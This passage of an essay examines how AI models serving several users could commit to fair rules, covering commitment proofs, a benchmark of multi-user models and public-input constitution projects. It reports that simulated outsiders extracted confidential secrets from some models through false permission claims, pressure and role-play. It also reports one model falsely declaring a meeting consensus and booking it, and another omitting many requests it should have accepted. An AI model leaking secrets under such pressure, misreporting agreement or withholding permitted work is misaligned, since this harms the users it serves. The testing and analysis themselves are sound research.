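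An outside auditor can compare private reports with the outcomes, but needs to know what to look for. The first version of Bernanke kept Google's average share of the price at about 14 per cent for each publisher while varying its share of individual sales. An auditor who checked only the averages would have found nothing unusual. Google also introduced at least four later versions between 2015 and 2024, so a single inspection would soon have been out of date. If the operator chooses and pays the auditor, users may not trust the result.

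In *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* (2023), Ran Canetti, Amos Fiat and Yannai Gonczarowski showed how an operator can commit to a rule and prove that it followed the rule, without revealing it or relying on a trusted third party. The operator first publishes a *cryptographic commitment*, which hides the rule from others and prevents the operator from changing it later. It then supplies *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One can prove that the hidden rule gives people no reason to lie, and another that the outcome came from that rule.

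A household doesn't need to hide the rule, but it could use the same tools to hide members' reports from each other. Each person would put their ideal temperature in a digital envelope, and the assistant would prove that its setting was the median of the numbers inside.

Such a proof covers only the calculation. It can't show that each envelope came from a different real person, so an operator could still add fake users, just as a dishonest seller adds fake bids. It also doesn't stop the assistant from changing the thermostat an hour later or using the reports for something else. Most people would also have to trust the software that checks the proof. Proving that a median was calculated correctly is simple, but proving that a company trained a large language model according to a particular rule would take vastly more computation.

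### Commitment that others can't see

Recent theory suggests that a provider would waste much of the benefit of securely binding its assistant if it didn't also prove that it had done so. Hongcheng Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies people or firms that offer a contract and may later break it. Some would lose more than others by breaking it, and only they know how much.

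In his main example, a company promises an investor an interest rate, the investor decides how much to lend, and the company then repays or defaults. If it defaults, a court gives its assets to the investor. A company known to have assets of 0.75 or more can credibly promise 50 per cent interest and gains 0.25. One known to have only 0.24 can't credibly promise more than 20 per cent, so it attracts a smaller loan and gains 0.16. If investors can't see a company's assets, the richer company also gains only 0.16.

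To see why, suppose both companies promised the same high rate and only the richer one intended to repay. The investor would lend cautiously for fear of default. The richer company could then offer a slightly lower rate. A company that planned to default wouldn't copy this offer, because it would never pay the interest anyway and would only get a smaller loan. An investor who realised this would trust the new offer, so the two companies would not keep promising the same high rate. Li proves that the only terms left are those the weakest company could honour.

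By analogy, if users can't tell a bound assistant from one that is free to break its rules, they may treat both as free and exaggerate their preferences. The analogy is loose, because Li's investor chooses how much to lend and has no preferences to report. His model also covers only a single deal, whereas most people would use an assistant many times. Earlier work on repeated dealings, which he discusses, found that hidden differences in commitment do affect the terms people agree on.

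Li's result also applies to certifying assistants. Information about commitment helps only if it rules out the weakest possible commitment. When a rating agency sorts borrowers into grades, every borrower in a grade gets the terms that the weakest one deserves. A certificate that an assistant can earn just by publishing its rule would do little to reassure users, because an assistant that ignores its rule could earn it too.

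## Tests of current assistants that serve several users

Instructions alone don't strictly commit a language model to a rule, because the model can fail to follow them. It might still follow the rule reliably enough that the difference hardly matters, and researchers can measure how reliably it does.

Yang and colleagues evaluated 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of tests in which each model served several users at once. The models had to choose between conflicting instructions, arrange meetings and guard confidential information.

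### Following a stated order of authority

In the tests of conflicting instructions, every user has an authority level. The model's instructions are to follow the user with the higher level when requests conflict, and to satisfy all other requests. For example, a chief executive may want to halt work on a new product while an engineer wants to continue the work and blog about it.

In 304 scenarios with two to ten users, the model only had to list the requests it would accept. Its F1 score is twice the number of requests it rightly accepted, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. For example, a model that should accept four requests but accepts only three of them, plus one it should refuse, scores 6/8, or 75 per cent. In another 1,298 scenarios, the model had to do the work, and software checked details such as whether a report stayed under 100 words.

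| Model | Choosing requests (F1, %) | Carrying them out (% accuracy) | Arranging meetings (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 64.8 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 59.7 |

GPT-5.2 did badly at choosing requests mainly because it left too many out. It accepted only 46 per cent of those it should have, and picked exactly the right set in 11 per cent of scenarios. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1, had scored 94.5. A group that relies on a model's usual behaviour instead of a binding rule could therefore find that an update has changed that behaviour.

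Models were also less accurate at carrying out requests when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 per cent on compatible requests to 86.8 per cent on conflicting ones. GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 92.4 to 82.0 per cent.

Disagreement may not explain the whole fall. Yang and colleagues also tested four other models on one user's request at a time. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 scored 87.3 on single requests from the compatible scenarios but only 66.5 on those from the conflicting scenarios, though neither set included rival requests. The conflicting scenarios seem to contain harder tasks, at least for this model. But removing the rival requests raised the scores of two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B, by 5.8 and 11.0 points.

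Another variation tested whether models follow the stated order of authority or infer rank from job titles. Yang and colleagues showed job titles next to the authority levels, gave the highest level to the most junior title, and explained in the prompt that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on seniority. If a model does this, users have a reason to mention a senior title even when titles don't count under the rule.

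An order of authority is an easy case among rules for combining preferences, because the person at the top wins every conflict and so has no reason to misstate what they want. Such an order is close to the dictatorship that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem permits. Housemates with equal standing need a rule that takes everyone's wishes into account, and Yang and colleagues leave such rules to future work. They also don't recommend a fixed hierarchy for real use.

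### Arranging a meeting

The meeting tests come closer to the thermostat problem, because the participants count equally. In 108 scenarios they all state their availability at the start, and in another 108 they reveal some of it only when the assistant asks. The assistant succeeds if it settles on a time that suits everyone who has to attend.

GLM-5.3, the best of the 26 models, succeeded in 85 per cent of cases when people stated everything at the start and 75 per cent when it had to ask. Weaker models sometimes announced an agreement that didn't exist. In one conversation, a participant said he was free on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00. Llama-3-70B declared a consensus on 10:30, told him it worked for him too, and booked it.

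Yang and colleagues then let a single organiser answer for everyone from the same calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models they tested, and GPT-5.2 went from 63 to 94 per cent when all availability was known at the start. So these models can usually find a suitable time, but they have trouble keeping track of who has said what. Success fell as groups grew from two people towards twenty.

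A language model played the participants. When Yang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini in this role, success fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the assistant and the type of scenario. Using human participants could change the results at least as much.

The tests also don't measure what a participant could gain by lying about their calendar. Suppose three colleagues are all free at 10:00 and 15:00. Two prefer the morning, and the third, who prefers the afternoon, claims to have a dentist's appointment at 10:00. An assistant that looks for a time to suit everyone will book 15:00, which counts as a success if the scorer relies on what people reported. An assistant could therefore score well while rewarding everyone who invents an appointment. To measure the gain from lying, researchers would have to give each participant a known preference, let them report what they liked,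 and compare the results with those of honest reports.

### Rules in prompts and rules in code

Yang and colleagues tried two ways to make models follow the order of authority when requests conflict. The first was a more detailed prompt that listed users with their authority levels and gave an explicit procedure for settling conflicts. The second was a gate that let only the requests from the users with the highest authority reach the model.

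| Model | Accuracy without and with the detailed prompt (%) | Accuracy without and with the gate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 73.7, 68.0 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9, 81.4 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5, 45.5 | 49.5, 64.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2, 67.5 | 60.3, 55.2 |

The detailed prompt clearly helped Qwen3-30B and hurt Claude-Sonnet-4.5, while the other two changes could be due to chance. Spelling out a rule more fully therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it better. The gate helped GPT-4o-mini a great deal. It may have hurt Qwen3-30B, though that could also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest such a drop can occur because filtering removes context a model needs.

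These figures measure how well the models did the work, not whether they followed the right user. Behind the gate, a model can't follow a lower-ranked user's request because it never receives it. It can still do the winning task badly, as GPT-4o-mini often did. The gate was a diagnostic tool that picked out the right requests in advance, so it doesn't show how well a real filter would work.

In the confidentiality tests, persistent users got some models to break a rule that existed only in the prompt. The prompt listed who could see a secret, such as a password, and told the model to refuse everyone else. In most of the tests, simulated outsiders then falsely claimed permission, applied pressure or played a role. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 protected the secret from 99 per cent of outsiders in its first reply but only 78 per cent by its last. The newer Claude-Sonnet-5 went from 99.7 to 91.1 per cent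 over ten rounds. GPT-5.2 never gave a secret away, but it gave authorised users what they asked for only 61 per cent of the time. The outsiders lied about their permissions rather than their preferences, but someone who wants a warmer room can be just as persistent.

A household could prevent this by taking the decision away from the model. The model would ask each person for their ideal temperature and pass the three numbers to a separate program, which would pick the middle one and have sole control of the thermostat. The person who likes 27 could then keep arguing without changing the temperature, because nobody can talk the program out of its rule. The program wouldn't be needed for the arithmetic, since the models in Du's tests applied a named rule without error.

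But the model still influences what goes into the program. If someone says only that they are freezing, the model has to turn this into a number, and it might choose a higher one for a user who complains more. The household can address this by having each person confirm their number before the program receives it. The problem is harder to fix when the model also decides which restaurants to shortlist, or whether two requests conflict at all, because it makes those decisions before the rule applies. The program also binds only the model. Its owner can rewrite it, so people still need a way to verify that the announced rule is the one that ran.

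### What developers promise when they ask the public

Developers also decide how their models should behave for millions of people, and some have asked the public for help. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an early attempt from 2023. Claude's training already used a "constitution", a list of principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

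The team selected statements with a formula that rewards agreement across groups. Software sorted the voters into two groups by similarity of opinion, estimated what share of each group agreed with a statement, and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other scores 0.72.

That would have been just below the cut-off of 0.723. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) explain in their paper on the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, that they worked down from the highest-scoring statement until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The formula had been public since 2021, and the instructions told participants that their answers would lead to rules for training a chatbot. But Huang and colleagues don't mention telling participants how the votes would count, and nobody could have known the cut-off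 beforehand because it depended on the statements and on how the researchers counted ideas. The researchers also merged similar statements and reworded the selected statements by hand, and they acknowledge that such choices affect how well the result represents the public.

The result didn't bind Anthropic either. The company presented the project as an experiment and trained two small test models, one on the public's principles and one on Anthropic's. At the time, Claude relied on the constitution Anthropic's employees had put together.

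To guard against careless answers, the organisers screened out people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI, and required participants to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. Neither Anthropic nor Huang and colleagues discuss strategic voting, although the formula doesn't rule it out. A statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 10 per cent in the other scores only 0.095, so people who coordinated their votes to look like a separate group might be able to block statements they disliked. A single voter could also vote against acceptable statements to improve a favourite's chances. With about a thousand participants and only a test model at stake, each person had little reason to vote strategically, but that could change if the vote decided how a widely used product behaved.

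OpenAI's exercise two years later left more to the company's judgement. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to each of between 5 and 20 prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Where they didn't, a researcher or a model drafted changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

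No published rule turned these rankings into changes, so this was close to cheap talk. This let the reviewers consider risks that the rankings didn't reveal, such as someone using a more permissive model to manipulate people on a large scale. A fixed rule would have allowed for such risks only if its designer had foreseen them. But participants had no assurance that their answers would change anything, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Its long list of limitations doesn't include strategic answers.

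OpenAI and Anthropic promise no more than this in their more recent statements. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as an evolving document and collective alignment as a way to gather public feedback. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans to understand what the public thinks and feels about AI, but that aim does not commit it to act on the answers. Anthropic also published a much longer constitution for Claude that year. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits Anthropic colleagues, external reviewers and several Claude models as contributors.

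According to *California Law Review*'s *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the new constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, and operators' instructions above users'. This order settles conflicts between roles, but three housemates who share one conversation are all users, so the order alone doesn't determine whose preferred temperature Claude should choose.

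### An assistant in the group chat

OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced that up to 20 people could share a conversation with the assistant. It suggested using group chats to find a restaurant that suits everyone's tastes, or to settle a friendly debate with ChatGPT as an "impartial referee". The announcement explains how ChatGPT decides when to speak, but not how it weighs one person's wishes against another's. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally*, ChatGPT would stay out of an argument about dinner unless someone brought it in.

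Users could write custom instructions for each chat, so a group could have told ChatGPT to count votes or take the median, but this rule would still have been part of a prompt.

In July 2026 OpenAI stopped people from creating or joining group chats. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* calls them a pilot and says the company still wants to make ChatGPT more collaborative.
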